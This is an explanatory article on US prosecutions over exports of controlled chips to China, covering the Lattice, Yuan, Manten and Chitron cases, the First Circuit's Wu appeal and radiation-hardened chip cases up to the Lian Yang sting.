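The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Major Cases List* (2006) gives the outcomes of deemed-export charges against several companies in 2004. New Focus, a Californian company, paid $200,000 over technology released to two Iranians and one Chinese national, and over unlicensed shipments of amplifiers. Fujitsu Network Communications paid $125,000 over technology released to Chinese and Ukrainian nationals.

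Suntek Microwave, also in California, faced a criminal case after training Chinese employees to make an export-controlled type of amplifier and shipping amplifiers to a Chinese state-controlled company. Suntek agreed to pay a criminal fine of $339,000, its former president was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, and BIS barred both from exporting for 20 years. Deemed exports could therefore form part of a criminal prosecution, though Suntek's case also involved physical shipments.

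### How the $560,000 fine compares with the maximum

The maximum fine varied more than tenfold between charges. A footnote in the charging letter gives the figures.

| Charges | Alleged conduct | Maximum per charge | Maximum in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One shipment of chips | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| 2–6 | Five shipments of chips | $120,000 | $600,000 |
| 7–8 | Two deemed exports | $11,000 | $22,000 |
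| 9–11 | Three deemed exports | $12,000 | $36,000 |
| 12 | Technical data sent to China | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$789,000** |

The large differences came from the dates. The Export Administration Act was back in force from 13 November 2000 to 20 August 2001, and its maximum penalty for goods controlled for national security was $120,000, adjusted for inflation. At other times the much lower IEEPA limit applied. Of the six shipment charges, the one with the lowest penalty was apparently for the April 2000 shipment, before the Act was revived.

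Lattice's potential fine was about six times the maximum for the 12 charges over Sun's server, mainly because half of Lattice's alleged violations fell under the revived Act.

Lattice paid 71% of the maximum fine. The settlement did not divide the sum between the charges, but the six lesser charges could have accounted for at most $69,000, so at least $491,000 must have been for the five later shipments and the data sent to China. Five of the 12 charges were for deemed exports, which could have accounted for at most $58,000.

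This was a high proportion for a company that had reported itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Voluntary Self Disclosure Cases FY2004* lists 12 such settlements, and the other 11 companies paid between 16% and 42% of their maximum penalties. BIS put Lattice's maximum at $786,000. The difference would disappear if the limit for every lesser charge had been $11,000.

BIS gave no reason for the high fine. The most likely explanation is that Lattice had sent military-grade goods to China, while most of the other companies had sold to less sensitive destinations. BIS praised Lattice in its announcement for disclosing the violations and cooperating fully, but listed the disclosure as partial because Lattice had left out the five deemed exports. That cannot fully explain the fine, because two other groups of companies had also made partial disclosures and paid only 20%. BIS also did not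 accuse Lattice of knowingly breaking the law, as it did the aircraft engine maker Pratt & Whitney, which paid 32% over technical data sent to China and other countries.

The settlement was otherwise mild. Lattice had 30 days to pay and risked a one-year export ban only if it paid late, whereas Sun had accepted a suspended ban that further violations could also have triggered. There was no hearing, and the final order repeated BIS's allegations and imposed the fine without finding that they were true.

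### A dispute over the word "ambient"

Because Lattice settled, no judge considered exactly which chips the temperature rule covered. The question arose again in December 2008, when Canadian border officers in Vancouver seized two packages of Lattice PLDs that Apex, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, was sending to Hong Kong. Canadian authorities and the FBI investigated, and the company's owners later blamed Lattice for the damage to their business.

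De Jaray, de Jaray and Oswald (2018) argued in *Plaintiffs' Complaint*, a lawsuit for at least $138 million, that the chips had never needed a licence. The rule applied to chips rated for an *ambient* (surrounding air) temperature of −55 to 125 degrees. Lattice's data sheets gave the same range for the *case*, the outside of the chip's package. A working chip heats its own case, so in air at 125 degrees the case would exceed the data sheet's limit. On this reading, Lattice had not rated the chips for the full ambient range, and the rule did not apply.

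The plaintiffs also alleged that Lattice had privately told government investigators that the chips were controlled but had not warned customers in its data sheets. They described the chips as 1989 designs that anyone could buy in Hong Kong or mainland China. Lattice was still contesting the suit in November 2023, according to Trade Law Daily's *US Chip Firm Misrepresented Export Control Status of Goods, Canadian Manufacturer Says* (2023).

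The argument about ambient temperature follows the wording of the rule closely. But it would remove many military-grade chips from the control list merely because their makers measured temperature at the case, which officials can hardly have intended. Even if the argument failed, it could make prosecution harder, because an exporter who had relied on the data sheet could claim an honest mistake.

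### The coal mine order

The second Lattice case began in May 2010, when a man calling himself Nick Bush contacted the company. He said he represented a New York business and wanted a programmable chip for use in an American coal mine. Prosecutors identified him as Wan Li Yuan, who lived in China. Lattice's general counsel told the Associated Press that the company found the inquiry suspicious and referred it to the authorities (*US says 2 in China tried to buy sensitive devices*).

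The New York business was real but had nothing to do with the order. According to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Individuals Charged in Scheme to Obtain Controlled Dual-Use American Technology* (2012), Yuan had set up a website and email addresses in the business's name. He asked suppliers to send the chips to a freight forwarder in New York, which he presented as part of the business. This made the order look like a domestic sale, so suppliers would have had no reason to apply for a licence. A second man, who used the name Jason Jiang, allegedly helped him.

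The men wanted military-grade versions of two PLD models, with ceramic packages instead of plastic. Prosecutors said that Yuan offered a distributor a "commission" to ignore his suspicion that the chips were going to China. Yuan also offered an undercover FBI employee $10,000 to deliver parts to Hong Kong. He and Jiang sent about $414,000 in down payments through ten transfers, and agents seized the money. Investigators knew of no chips that the two men had obtained.

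A grand jury indicted them on 28 September 2011. The court kept the indictment sealed until 18 December 2012. Sealing usually gives agents a chance to arrest suspects who travel without knowing about the charges. Of the 12 counts, one was for conspiring to break the export rules and smuggle goods, and another was for conspiring to launder money. The other ten were for money laundering, the same number as the transfers. Each of those ten counts carried up to 20 years in prison, according to Oregon Business' *Chinese men accused of trying to smuggle Lattice Semiconductor chips*.

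The law behind the money-laundering charges forbids sending money into the United States to promote certain offences, including export violations, even if the money does not come from crime. Prosecutors could therefore treat each down payment as a serious crime, although the suppliers had shipped nothing.

If the allegations were accurate, the evidence of guilty knowledge was far stronger than anything BIS had alleged against Lattice. But the United States had no extradition treaty with China through which to bring the men to trial. The Export Law Blog's *Two Men in China Indicted by U.S. for Export Violations* said China would probably not allow an arrest, and treated the seized money as some consolation. The prosecutor declined to discuss why the men had wanted the chips.

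### Keeping the money without a trial

US Attorney Amanda Marshall said that when the government could not arrest people overseas, it would "seek to forfeit any assets we find in the United States". Forfeiture is the legal step after seizure that makes the government the owner of money it previously only held.

Criminal forfeiture normally follows a conviction, which was unlikely here. In civil forfeiture, as the Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* (2015) explains, the property is the defendant, and the government has to connect it with a violation. The owner can contest the case, but a court may refuse to hear an owner who stays abroad to avoid related criminal charges. Yuan might therefore have had to come to Oregon and face arrest to ask for his money back.

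This procedure has worked in other export cases. In 2023, a federal judge in Connecticut ordered the forfeiture of $484,696 that a manufacturer had received for a precision grinding machine bound for Russia, according to the Department of Justice. An intermediary company had already pleaded guilty in that case.

The Yuan case appears to have had no comparable public ending. The Department of Justice's February 2013 *Summary of Major U.S. Export Enforcement, Economic Espionage* listed the charges and the seizure but no further result. The department does not appear to have announced an arrest, a trial or a forfeiture order since then. The government may still have kept the money lawfully, because an agency can forfeit seized property worth up to $500,000 without going to court if no one files a claim in time.

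### What the two cases achieved

The Yuan investigation prevented an export, while the fine against Lattice came more than three years after its last alleged shipment of chips. The seizure also cost the buyers about three-quarters as much as Lattice had paid in its fine. Yuan probably faced no consequences beyond the lost deposits and the risk of arrest if he travelled. He could have tried again under another name, and whoever wanted the chips could have hired someone else.

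BIS had more lasting influence over Lattice, which had a business in Oregon to protect. According to BIS, the company introduced new export controls after the first case. Six years later, it reported a suspicious customer. Lattice might have done so without the first case, but encouraging this sort of vigilance is one of the main purposes of a civil settlement. The sting depended on Lattice's report, because the chips were to be delivered to New York, and customs officers would have had nothing to check until someone tried to send them abroad.

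Prosecutors obtained prison sentences in a later FPGA case because agents arrested the buyers in Connecticut. According to the Department of Justice's *Citizen of China Who Attempted Illegal Export of Advanced Military Computer Chips*, a judge sentenced Jiang Yan, of Shenzhen, to about 12 months for trying to export military and satellite chips to China without a licence and for a related counterfeiting conspiracy. The Register's *Chinese chap in the clink for trying to swap US Navy FPGAs* (2016) identified the chips as FPGAs from Xilinx, a Californian manufacturer. They were radiation-hardened, so they were more tightly controlled than Lattice's.

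In another indictment, prosecutors in Texas accused Hans De Geetere, a Belgian, of smuggling FPGAs and infrared cameras between March 2016 and February 2018. According to the court documents summarised by the IRS, only the cameras were for China, and the FPGAs were for Russia.

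## Trading companies that supplied Chinese military research institutes: Manten and Chitron

The men who ordered Lattice's chips stayed in China, beyond the reach of US prosecutors. Other Chinese buyers relied on small trading companies in the United States, whose staff bought chips from American distributors like any domestic customer and then shipped them abroad. Agents could search these companies' offices and arrest the people involved. Manten Electronics of New Jersey and Chitron Electronics of Massachusetts both supplied research institutes that worked for the Chinese military. Manten's four owners pleaded guilty in 2005, and its president was sentenced to 44 months in prison. Chitron's owner and its manager were convicted at trial in 2010, then partly won an appeal over who decides whether a chip is on a control list.

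### Manten's orders for two research institutes

Manten was a family business in Mount Laurel, New Jersey. Xu Weibo was its president, and his wife, Xiu Ling Chen, organised its purchases. Her brother, Hao Li Chen, was vice-president, and his wife, Kwan Chun Chan, was the bookkeeper and receptionist. All four were naturalised US citizens.

In *United States of America v. Xu Weibo*, Commerce Department agent Thomas Williams (2004) alleged that they had made at least 15 illegal shipments to China, worth more than $300,000 in total. He said the customers included two state institutes. The 20th Research Institute in Xi'an worked on military radio navigation, aircraft landing systems and satellite positioning, and BIS had put it on the Entity List in May 2001. The 41st Research Institute developed military amplifiers and devices for testing military instruments.

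One of the orders began in October 2003 with a fax from a Chinese broker who bought for the 20th institute and others. The broker wanted two amplifier models and noted that they "may need export licenses". Both were monolithic microwave integrated circuits (MMICs), single chips that amplify or process microwave signals. Manufacturers used these amplifiers in mobile phones and wireless computers, and in fighter aircraft radars.

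Manten ordered the amplifiers from a distributor in Idaho, which replied that they were export-controlled and asked who would use them. The broker suggested naming an American supplier. On 10 December Xu signed a form certifying that he knew the government controlled the chips, and named a New Jersey company, GMC, as the user. Xu was also the president of GMC, a shell company whose address was the vice-president's home. According to Williams, Manten's staff told distributors at least 12 times in about five months that GMC was the user.

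That December Manten sent 1,100 of the amplifiers to the broker in Xi'an under invented model numbers. Xu and the broker had agreed to avoid FedEx and use a shipping company owned by the Chinese government. The broker paid about $83,050 for the amplifiers, or roughly $75 a chip, and another $33,280 for programmable logic from a California manufacturer.

The 41st institute dealt with Manten directly. In November 2003 it asked for prices on four MMICs that Williams said were on the Munitions List, so no one could have obtained a licence to send them to China. Manten shipped ten chips of one model in February 2004. The institute also wanted twenty of another model, but the distributor would not book that order without a statement of who would use the chips. Xu and his brother-in-law discussed supplying the statement, then tried a distributor in Arizona. At the end of January they told the institute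 that this distributor would need an export licence too.

Asking a buyer to name the end user therefore stopped one order but not the other. It worked only when Manten was unwilling to lie in writing, since a distributor in Idaho could not easily find out that GMC was a private house. The forms later helped prosecutors, because Xu's signature was evidence that he knew the chips were controlled.

### Four guilty pleas

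Agents arrested the four on 1 July 2004. They also arrested three people from Universal Technologies, another exporter in Mount Laurel. A grand jury later indicted that company's president and his wife on 46 counts, US Attorney Christopher Christie announced.

The Manten defendants pleaded guilty in September 2005. Xu admitted one count of conspiracy and one violation of each of the two main export laws, one for dual-use goods and one for munitions. The other three admitted only the conspiracy. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Owners/Operators of New Jersey Company Admit Illegally Selling National-Security Sensitive Items* (2005), an export violation carried up to ten years in prison and the conspiracy up to five, so the pleas limited the other three to a maximum of five years. Prosecutors dropped a wire fraud charge that had been in the original complaint.

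All four agreed to forfeit $391,337, their revenue from the illegal exports. Judge Joseph Greenaway sentenced them on 1 May 2006.

| Defendant | Role at Manten | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Xu Weibo | President | 44 months in prison |
| Hao Li Chen | Vice-president | 30 months in prison |
| Xiu Ling Chen | Purchasing | 18 months in prison |
| Kwan Chun Chan | Accounts | Two years' probation, including six months' home confinement |

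The sentences are a poor guide to what the judge thought the exports alone deserved. Prosecutors wrote to him supporting lower sentences for Xu and Kwan Chun Chan, who had helped with other investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Owners/Operators of New Jersey Company Sentenced for Illegally Selling National-Security Sensitive* (2006). The judge went below the guideline range for Xiu Ling Chen because of mental illness, and prosecutors did not object. Hao Li Chen was the only one of the four for whom the department mentioned no ground for leniency beyond the guilty plea.

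The case of William Tsu, a Beijing resident, moved faster. Agents arrested him in January 2009, he pleaded guilty in March, and a judge in Los Angeles sentenced him to 40 months in August. *Three Men Sentenced to Federal Prison for Illegally Exporting Highly Sensitive U.S* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, 2009) reports that he illegally shipped more than 400 integrated circuits. He sent them through Cheerway Trading, a California company that prosecutors called a front for his Beijing business, whose catalogue promised to "revitalize the Chinese military industry". Prosecutors said his customers included the 704 Research Institute, part of China's state-owned space industry.

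### Chitron's offices in Shenzhen and Massachusetts

Chitron was a far larger business than Manten. Zhen Zhou Wu, a Chinese national with a US graduate education, founded it in Shenzhen in 1996 to buy electronic parts abroad and sell them in China. That year he also opened a buying office in Massachusetts, run by his wife, Yufeng Wei. They divorced in 1999 but kept working together, and Wu directed the office from Shenzhen through daily messages and task lists. By 2007 Chitron had more than 200 employees and bought tens of millions of dollars' worth of American parts a year, according to Chief Judge Lynch (2013) in *US v. Wu*, the First Circuit's opinion on their appeal.

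Wu sought out military customers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Convicted of Illegally Exporting Electronics Components*, they included many institutes of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that develops and makes electronics for the Chinese military. The two institutes that Manten supplied belonged to the same group. Wu hired an engineer in Shenzhen to work with military buyers, and by 2007 these buyers accounted for a quarter of Chitron's sales. Many of the parts Chitron sold probably needed no licence.

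Suppliers delivered everything to the office in Waltham, Massachusetts, where staff inspected the parts and combined them into larger packages. Wei or a colleague then filled in the export declaration. Wei always wrote that the goods needed no licence, that Hong Kong was their final destination and that a freight company there was the final recipient. The freight company forwarded the packages to Shenzhen. In 2005 Chitron replaced the freight company with its own one-room office in Hong Kong, staffed by one part-time employee who otherwise worked in Shenzhen.

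Wu and Wei said they used this route because it was cheaper than shipping to China directly. It may have been cheaper, but it also kept China off the paperwork. The First Circuit readily found that the parts went on to the mainland. When agents arrested Wu, he was carrying sales spreadsheets with Chinese customers' addresses, and a document on Wei's computer gave the share of mainland customers as 99%.

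### The evidence of what Wu and Wei knew

Chitron never applied for an export licence for any part. Prosecutors used ten years of internal correspondence to show that this was deliberate. Someone in the Massachusetts office had printed pages of the export regulations as early as 1996 and put them in a box marked "Wu files". In April 1997 Wei told Wu that a delivery company had said one part needed a licence. She also told him that a supplier had refused to sell to her after she mentioned a customer in China, which she called a "big lesson". Wu replied that she did not need to tell suppliers she sold to China.

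Suppliers asked more questions after 2000. Maylyn Murphy, who bought parts for Chitron, repeatedly told Wu that suppliers wanted to know where the parts were going. He answered that the key was to "avoid submitting end user information". In August 2002 Wei worried that customs officers might recognise a part number and suggested putting a different one on the shipping papers. On another occasion she told Wu that, "to make it simple", she had stated a value below $2,500, the level at which many shipments needed a declaration.

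In 2007 Stephen Gigliotti, who had taken over from Wei as office manager, attended a day of training on export law. It alarmed him, and he proposed new procedures. Wu told him that the rules did not apply to shipments to Hong Kong and that the changes would cost too much. When Gigliotti raised the matter again that October, Wu said, "I'm not afraid to go to jail. Are you?" Gigliotti resigned the next day. Wu introduced formal checks and appointed a compliance officer only after that. The officer, Bo Li, later pleaded guilty to making false statements on shipping documents.

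In her defence, Wei testified that she had misunderstood the form and took the "ultimate consignee" to be whoever received the package. But a former employee said that a Commerce Department official had explained the term to her by telephone and that she had passed the explanation on to Wei.

The jury did not see the document most helpful to Wei, a January 2003 email in which she asked a lawyer for an expert in export regulations. She wrote that Chitron always followed the rules, but "sometimes we are not 100% sure about the law". Her defense lawyer gave the email to prosecutors only on the twentieth day of the trial and withdrew it when they objected. The judge refused to admit it the next day. The email might have suggested that Wei was honestly confused, though it also showed that she knew there were rules to ask about.

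### The verdicts and first sentences

Agents arrested Wu and Wei in 2008, and a grand jury indicted them on 34 counts. After a 23-day trial in Boston, a trial jury convicted them on about half the counts on 17 May 2010.

| Charge | Wu | Wei | Result of the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting phase shifters on the Munitions List, June 2006 | 2 | 2 | Vacated |
| Exporting dual-use converters, 2004–2007 | 12 | 7 | Upheld |
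| Conspiring to break both sets of export rules | 1 | 1 | Upheld |
| False export declarations | 2 | 2 | Upheld |
| Immigration fraud | – | 1 | Upheld |
| **Total** | **17** | **13** | |

The immigration charge arose from Wei's 2002 application for permanent residence. She left out her first two years at Chitron, when her visa may not have allowed her to work. She said she had been a volunteer, but her contract gave her a 5% stake in the company as compensation. She also answered no to a question about whether she intended to break export laws.

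In January 2011 Judge Patti Saris sentenced Wu to 97 months in prison and Wei to 36. Wu also had to pay a $15,000 fine and forfeit $65,881.71, according to WTTL's *Chitron Fined for Exports to China, Owner Sent to Jail* (2011). Before the sentencing, a Defense Department agency told the court that the exports seriously threatened US security and that the parts were "vital" for Chinese military radar and electronic warfare. ICE's *Massachusetts resident sentenced to 36 months in prison for illegally exporting electronics* (2011) quoted the agency as saying that the Chinese armed forces actively sought such parts. The agency assessed what the parts could do, and prosecutors did not have to trace any of them to a particular weapon.

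### The $15.5 million fine

The jury also convicted the US company, Chitron Electronics, Inc., and Saris fined it $15.5 million. This was almost twice the fine IBM's Russian subsidiary had paid in 1998, although IBM was a much larger company.

The fine was probably the legal maximum. Prosecutors had said the company faced up to $1 million for each Munitions List count and $500,000 for each count over dual-use parts. The court also ordered it to pay a special assessment of $10,400, which implies 26 counts at the corporate rate of $400 per felony. Five counts at $1 million and 21 at $500,000 would come to exactly $15.5 million.

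No department or court appears to have announced collecting the fine. The company had little obvious means to pay it, since it was the buying office of a Chinese parent and its owner was in prison. In 2012 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) recorded the fine in its *Order Denying Export Privileges* but did not mention payment. BIS had invited the US company, its parent and the Hong Kong branch to object to an export ban, and none of them replied. The size of the fine is therefore weak evidence of what the exports cost Chitron, though it shows how seriously the court took the case.

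The parent company in Shenzhen was even harder to punish. Prosecutors had charged it with the same export crimes, and it asked the court to dismiss the charges (Saris, 2009, *U.S. v. Chitron Electronics Co. Ltd*). The charges stood, but the parent refused to appear for trial. The Justice Department said in May 2010 that the court had fined the company $1.9 million for contempt. *Convicted Chinese Co. Fined $2M Over Chip Exports* (Stride, 2011) reported in February 2011 that a judge had approved a contempt fine of nearly $2 million, probably the same penalty made final. A US court had no straightforward way to collect the fine from a company in Shenzhen.

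BIS had more control over the parent's access to American goods. Its 2012 order barred all three Chitron companies from US exports until January 2021, ten years after the US company's sentencing. BIS said that Chitron's customers had included organisations on the Entity List, and its *Order Denying Export Privileges* against Wei, issued the same year, made the same point about her exports. The bans were an obstacle for a company that sold American parts, but only if suppliers knew who they were dealing with, and Chitron had spent a decade hiding that from them.

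### Why the court rejected the claim that the rules were too vague

Wu and Wei appealed to the First Circuit, and their lawyers included the Harvard professor Alan Dershowitz. Retired Supreme Court Justice David Souter was one of the three judges. The main dispute concerned two models of phase shifter that Chitron had sent to China in June 2006. A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically, instead of turning a dish, by having its many small antennas transmit at slightly different times. Phase shifters set those differences.

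The prosecution said the chips fell under Category XI(c) of the Munitions List, which described parts for military electronics in general terms, without frequencies, power levels or model numbers. Wu and Wei argued that this description was unconstitutional because it did not tell people what they could lawfully export.

The court reasoned that a rule can be hard to apply without being vague. Category XI(c) made clear which facts mattered: what the manufacturer had designed the chip for, whether the chip worked with the listed military equipment, and whether it had normal commercial uses. Experts for both sides had testified on those facts, and disagreement between them would not make the rule vague.

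The court then asked whether the rule was clear enough for these two defendants, since someone who plainly breaks a rule cannot complain that it might confuse others. It held them to a stricter standard than an ordinary person because they ran a large exporting business and pursued military customers. Wu had also presented himself to customers as an expert in export compliance.

The suppliers' paperwork was probably the most damaging evidence on this point. Richardson Electronics, a distributor, had warned Chitron before the exports that both models came under Category XI and the State Department's control. Wu and Wei objected that the warnings only said an export "may" require permission. The court thought that wording was enough to make an exporter inquire.

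Disagreement among its own officials weakened the government's position. The Commerce Department classified the phase shifters as dual-use goods in February 2002, but in August 2003 a Defense Department committee privately told the manufacturer that they belonged under the State Department's munitions rules. An exporter who asked the wrong department could therefore have received the wrong answer. The First Circuit replied that police officers may also disagree about how to measure a shotgun barrel, and that this does not make a legal limit on barrel length vague. The comparison slightly favors the government, because anyone can check a barrel's length, whereas a chip's purpose depends partly on the manufacturer's intentions. But Wu and Wei had not relied on the Commerce Department's classification, so the disagreement did not mislead them.

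### Why the phase-shifter convictions failed

The same disagreement helped Wu and Wei with their second argument. Saris had told the jurors not to consider whether the State Department was right to treat the phase shifters as munitions. They only had to decide whether the Secretary of State had determined that the chips were on the list at the time of export.

The department had made no official determination by June 2006. It ruled on one model in December 2007, 18 months after the shipments. It never ruled on the other, but certified to the court before the trial that the chip had been on the list.

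The First Circuit held that this instruction had kept the jury from deciding a necessary part of the crime. Most crimes require both a guilty act and a guilty mind. The court gave the example of a federal law that requires owners to register any shotgun with a barrel shorter than 18 inches. Someone who wrongly believes that the barrel of their unregistered shotgun is below that length has a guilty mind, but has not committed the crime. In the same way, even if Wu and Wei believed that the phase shifters were munitions, the jury still had to decide whether they were.

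The government defended the instruction partly by arguing that the Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing the designation of items as defence articles in regulations. Courts had disagreed about whether this bar also covered the State Department's rulings on individual products. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, said in 2009 that it did not, while a trial court in Washington had sided with the government in 1996. The First Circuit declined to settle the question. It objected to the timing, because officials cannot decide after an export that it was illegal and then require a jury to agree.

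The government also argued that classification was a question of law, which judges decide. The First Circuit answered that its precedents made an item's presence on the Munitions List an element of the offence, and the Constitution entitles a defendant to have a jury decide every element. Finally, the government cited two cases in which jurors had to accept an official designation. In both, however, officials had made the designation before the defendant acted, so the jury only had to find that it existed.

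An appeals court can uphold a conviction despite a mistaken jury instruction if it is sure beyond reasonable doubt that a properly instructed jury would have reached the same verdict. The First Circuit could not be sure of this for the phase shifters, because the defence had contested their classification at trial, the chips apparently had uses in mobile phones and civil aviation, and two government departments had reached different conclusions. It therefore vacated each defendant's convictions on both counts.

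### Why most of the convictions survived

Saris had given the jury a similar instruction about the digital and analogue converters. The First Circuit said that this would also have been wrong if it meant accepting a classification that the Commerce Department had made during the investigation, but that any mistake was harmless. The published temperature limit covered the converters, which anyone could check against the manufacturer's data sheet, and a Commerce Department expert had taken the jurors through the comparison. Wu and Wei did not dispute that the parts were converters or that the temperature ratings were correct.

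Wu and Wei's conviction for conspiring to export munitions did not depend on whether the phase shifters were on the Munitions List. The crime is the agreement, so the goods do not have to be what the conspirators think they are. The court compared the case to a plan to sell cocaine that turns out to be a harmless powder.

The court also upheld the false-declaration counts, because the forms gave the wrong destination regardless of what the parts were. In all, it upheld 15 of Wu's 17 convictions and 11 of Wei's 13, and sent the case back to Saris for resentencing.

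Wu's sentence fell from 97 to 84 months in September 2013, with the same $15,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Chinese National Sentenced For Illegally Exporting Military Electronics Components*. Wei's fell from 36 to 23 months, followed by two years of supervised release, according to the same office's *Woman Sentenced For Illegally Exporting Electronics Components Used In Military Radar*. The 13-month reduction was over a third of Wei's original sentence but less than a seventh of Wu's. Both faced deportation afterwards.

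The reduction was probably small because the guidelines set the same base offence level, 26, for most munitions exports and for evading national security controls on dual-use goods. The converter counts alone could therefore have led to a long sentence.

### What prosecutors must prove about a chip's classification

After *Wu*, a prosecutor in the First Circuit who charges a completed export must prove to the jury beyond a reasonable doubt that the chip met the control list's description when it left the country. An official can still explain the list and give an opinion. The ruling binds federal courts only in most of New England and in Puerto Rico, though judges elsewhere may follow it.

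How much work this adds for prosecutors depends on how officials wrote the control. If the control sets a numerical limit, a data sheet and an expert may be enough, although lawyers in the later prosecution of Yi-Chi Shih disputed even the phrase "rated for operation". If the control describes a chip's purpose, prosecutors need evidence about who designed the chip, what equipment it was designed for, and who else buys it. The manufacturer holds much of that evidence, so its cooperation can matter as much as the defendant's emails.

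An official ruling made before the export would avoid the timing problem. But such rulings are unpublished, so prosecutors would still have to show separately that the exporter knew the chip was controlled. They can also charge conspiracy, which avoids the classification question, but the general conspiracy law used in *Wu* carries a maximum sentence of five years.

The First Circuit accepted that its decision might complicate enforcement, but said juries already handle patent and tax cases of similar difficulty. It also noted that the State Department was dealing with much of the problem itself. In November 2012, the department had proposed replacing the general description in Category XI(c) with a list of specific parts, including phase shifters.

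## Radiation-hardened chips for satellites: prosecutions from 2010 to 2019

The Chitron appeal was partly about chips that could equally have been used in mobile phones. Chips built to survive strong radiation have far fewer ordinary uses, and most of their buyers make satellites, missiles or nuclear equipment. Between 2010 and 2019, nine people in six US cases pleaded guilty and were convicted over attempts to get such chips to China. Their prison sentences ranged from about 12 months to 46 months, although much of their conduct was similar.

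### What radiation does to a circuit

Electronic parts are exposed to strong radiation mainly in space, near a nuclear explosion, and around reactors and particle accelerators, according to NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command. Satellites lack the atmosphere that protects equipment on the ground from most space radiation, and usually no one can repair them.

Some radiation damage builds up slowly. A transistor is an electrical switch, and a thin insulating layer separates its control terminal from the current it switches. Radiation knocks electrons loose in that layer and leaves positive charge trapped there. Over months or years, the transistor starts to leak current or switch at the wrong voltage, and eventually the chip fails. BAE Systems' *Radiation-hardened electronics*, a manufacturer's product page, describes this as faster ageing.

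A single fast particle can also disrupt a chip immediately by leaving a trail of electric charge, which may change a stored 0 to a 1. The chip survives, but the computer holds a wrong number or instruction. In a more serious failure, called latch-up, the particle opens an unintended path through the chip, and the surge of current can burn it out. Russian investigators blamed unhardened chips for the loss of their Phobos spacecraft, according to AmericaSpace's *Surging Chinese Espionage Targets U.S. Space Components* (2012).

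Engineers change the chip itself because the most energetic particles pass through any thickness of metal shielding that a rocket can reasonably lift. They may build the transistors on an insulating base, which reduces the charge a particle can deposit and blocks the path that causes latch-up. They may also give each memory cell duplicate storage points, or build three copies of a circuit and use the answer that at least two of them produce. These measures take up space and usually make the chip slower than a commercial one of the same age.

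During the Cold War, designers hardened military electronics against nuclear attack almost regardless of cost, but the growth of commercial satellites has made them consider how much protection each system needs, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *The evolving world of radiation-hardened electronics*. A hardened chip is therefore weaker evidence of a weapons programme than of a space programme. Defense One (2013) similarly linked strong demand from Asia to the fact that several countries there had satellites to protect from solar flares and cosmic rays.

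### Why manufacturers notice an unfamiliar buyer

Few companies make these chips, because the market is small and testing is slow. The Air Force Research Laboratory had invested in the technology behind one memory chip that Texas Instruments released commercially. *AFRL Leads Innovation with Texas Instruments Release* (Blaylock, 2012) reported that, before the release, engineers ran the chip for more than 2,000 hours without a failure and planned another 2,000. A Defense Department agency keeps a list of qualified manufacturers, which includes a BAE Systems plant in Manassas, Virginia.

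Demand for radiation-hardened chips comes from a few large projects. Chip makers were affected when the government cancelled a military communications satellite system and NASA's Constellation rockets, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Radiation-hardened electronics technology remains stable amid steady demand in the space market* (2010). Salespeople in this market probably know most of the serious customers.

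The chips are also expensive. In one case, a buyer paid an average of about $1,760 each for 312 memory chips, whereas Manten's customer had paid about $75 each for its amplifiers. A stranger who orders several hundred hardened chips is therefore making a large purchase of a product with few known uses.

Until 2014 the Munitions List covered many of these chips as parts for spacecraft, which ruled out any sale to China. The government then moved most of them to the Commerce Department's list, but in practice sales to China remained largely blocked because BIS had a policy of refusing licences for them.

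### Two executives arrested in Hungary

Hong Wei Xian and Li Li were the president and vice-president of Beijing Starcreates, a company that imported memory chips and sold them to China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state-owned group that develops missiles and launch rockets. From April 2009 they tried to buy thousands of radiation-hardened chips from a company in Virginia. The chips were programmable read-only memories (PROMs), which store the program that starts a computer.

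The Virginia company reported the inquiry, and agents began an undercover operation, according to NBC Washington's *Chinese Execs Plead to Attempting to Export Military-Grade Microchips*. Xian and Li Li later admitted they had known they needed a licence. They had not applied because they would have had to name China Aerospace as the user. They planned instead to split the order into several shipments and have the seller deliver them to other countries.

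Hungarian authorities arrested both executives on 1 September 2010 at the request of the United States. They agreed to go there without an extradition hearing, and US marshals took custody of them seven months later. Prosecutors had charged them with conspiracy, which carried up to five years in prison, and attempted export of munitions, which carried up to 20, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Charged with Illegally Attempting to Export Military Satellite Components*. They pleaded guilty only to conspiracy, so they faced at most five years, ICE noted.

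Judge Gerald Bruce Lee sentenced each defendant to 24 months on 30 September 2011. He had already allowed for their time in a Hungarian jail, so it would not count again toward the sentence. They therefore spent the equivalent of a 31-month sentence in custody, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Nationals Sentenced 24 Months for Illegally Attempting to Export Radiation-Hardened Microchips* (2011). Prosecutors did not accuse them of getting any chips out of the United States.

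### Lian Yang's test purchase in Seattle

Lian Yang was a software engineer near Seattle who had worked for Microsoft and become a US citizen in 1999. A college friend in China asked him to find chips for another buyer. Yang wrote in a March 2010 email that the parts were for China Aerospace, the same group that Xian and Li Li supplied, according to *Inside China's military buildup*, a Reuters investigation by Lague, Shiffman and Wilson (2013).

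Yang took his plan to a family friend with experience in international trade, who contacted the FBI and began recording their conversations. They discussed setting up a Nevada company that would claim to want the chips for research and would hide Yang's Chinese surname from suppliers. The order grew to 300 hardened programmable chips for $620,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Woodinville Man Charged in Connection with Attempts to Ship Sensitive Military Technology* (2010).

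In September 2010 the friend introduced Yang to two undercover FBI agents over dinner. The agents said they knew people who could forge paperwork and get the chips, and they led Yang to confirm that he knew the deal was illegal. Prosecutors had other evidence that he knew this. When Yang returned from China that July, officials had questioned him about equipment in his luggage and gone over the export rules with him. He had also proposed false invoices and talked about removing the part numbers from the chips.

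The agents nearly undermined their own case by blaming a delay on "compliance paperwork" that the government still had to review and sign. Burns (2010), in *Software Engineer Caught in Export Sting*, thought this would make it harder to prove that Yang knew he was breaking the law, since it suggested that officials were approving the sale. Yang had also told the friend at the start that he did not want to do anything illegal. A jury might have had to decide whether investigators had drawn him into a crime he would not otherwise have committed.

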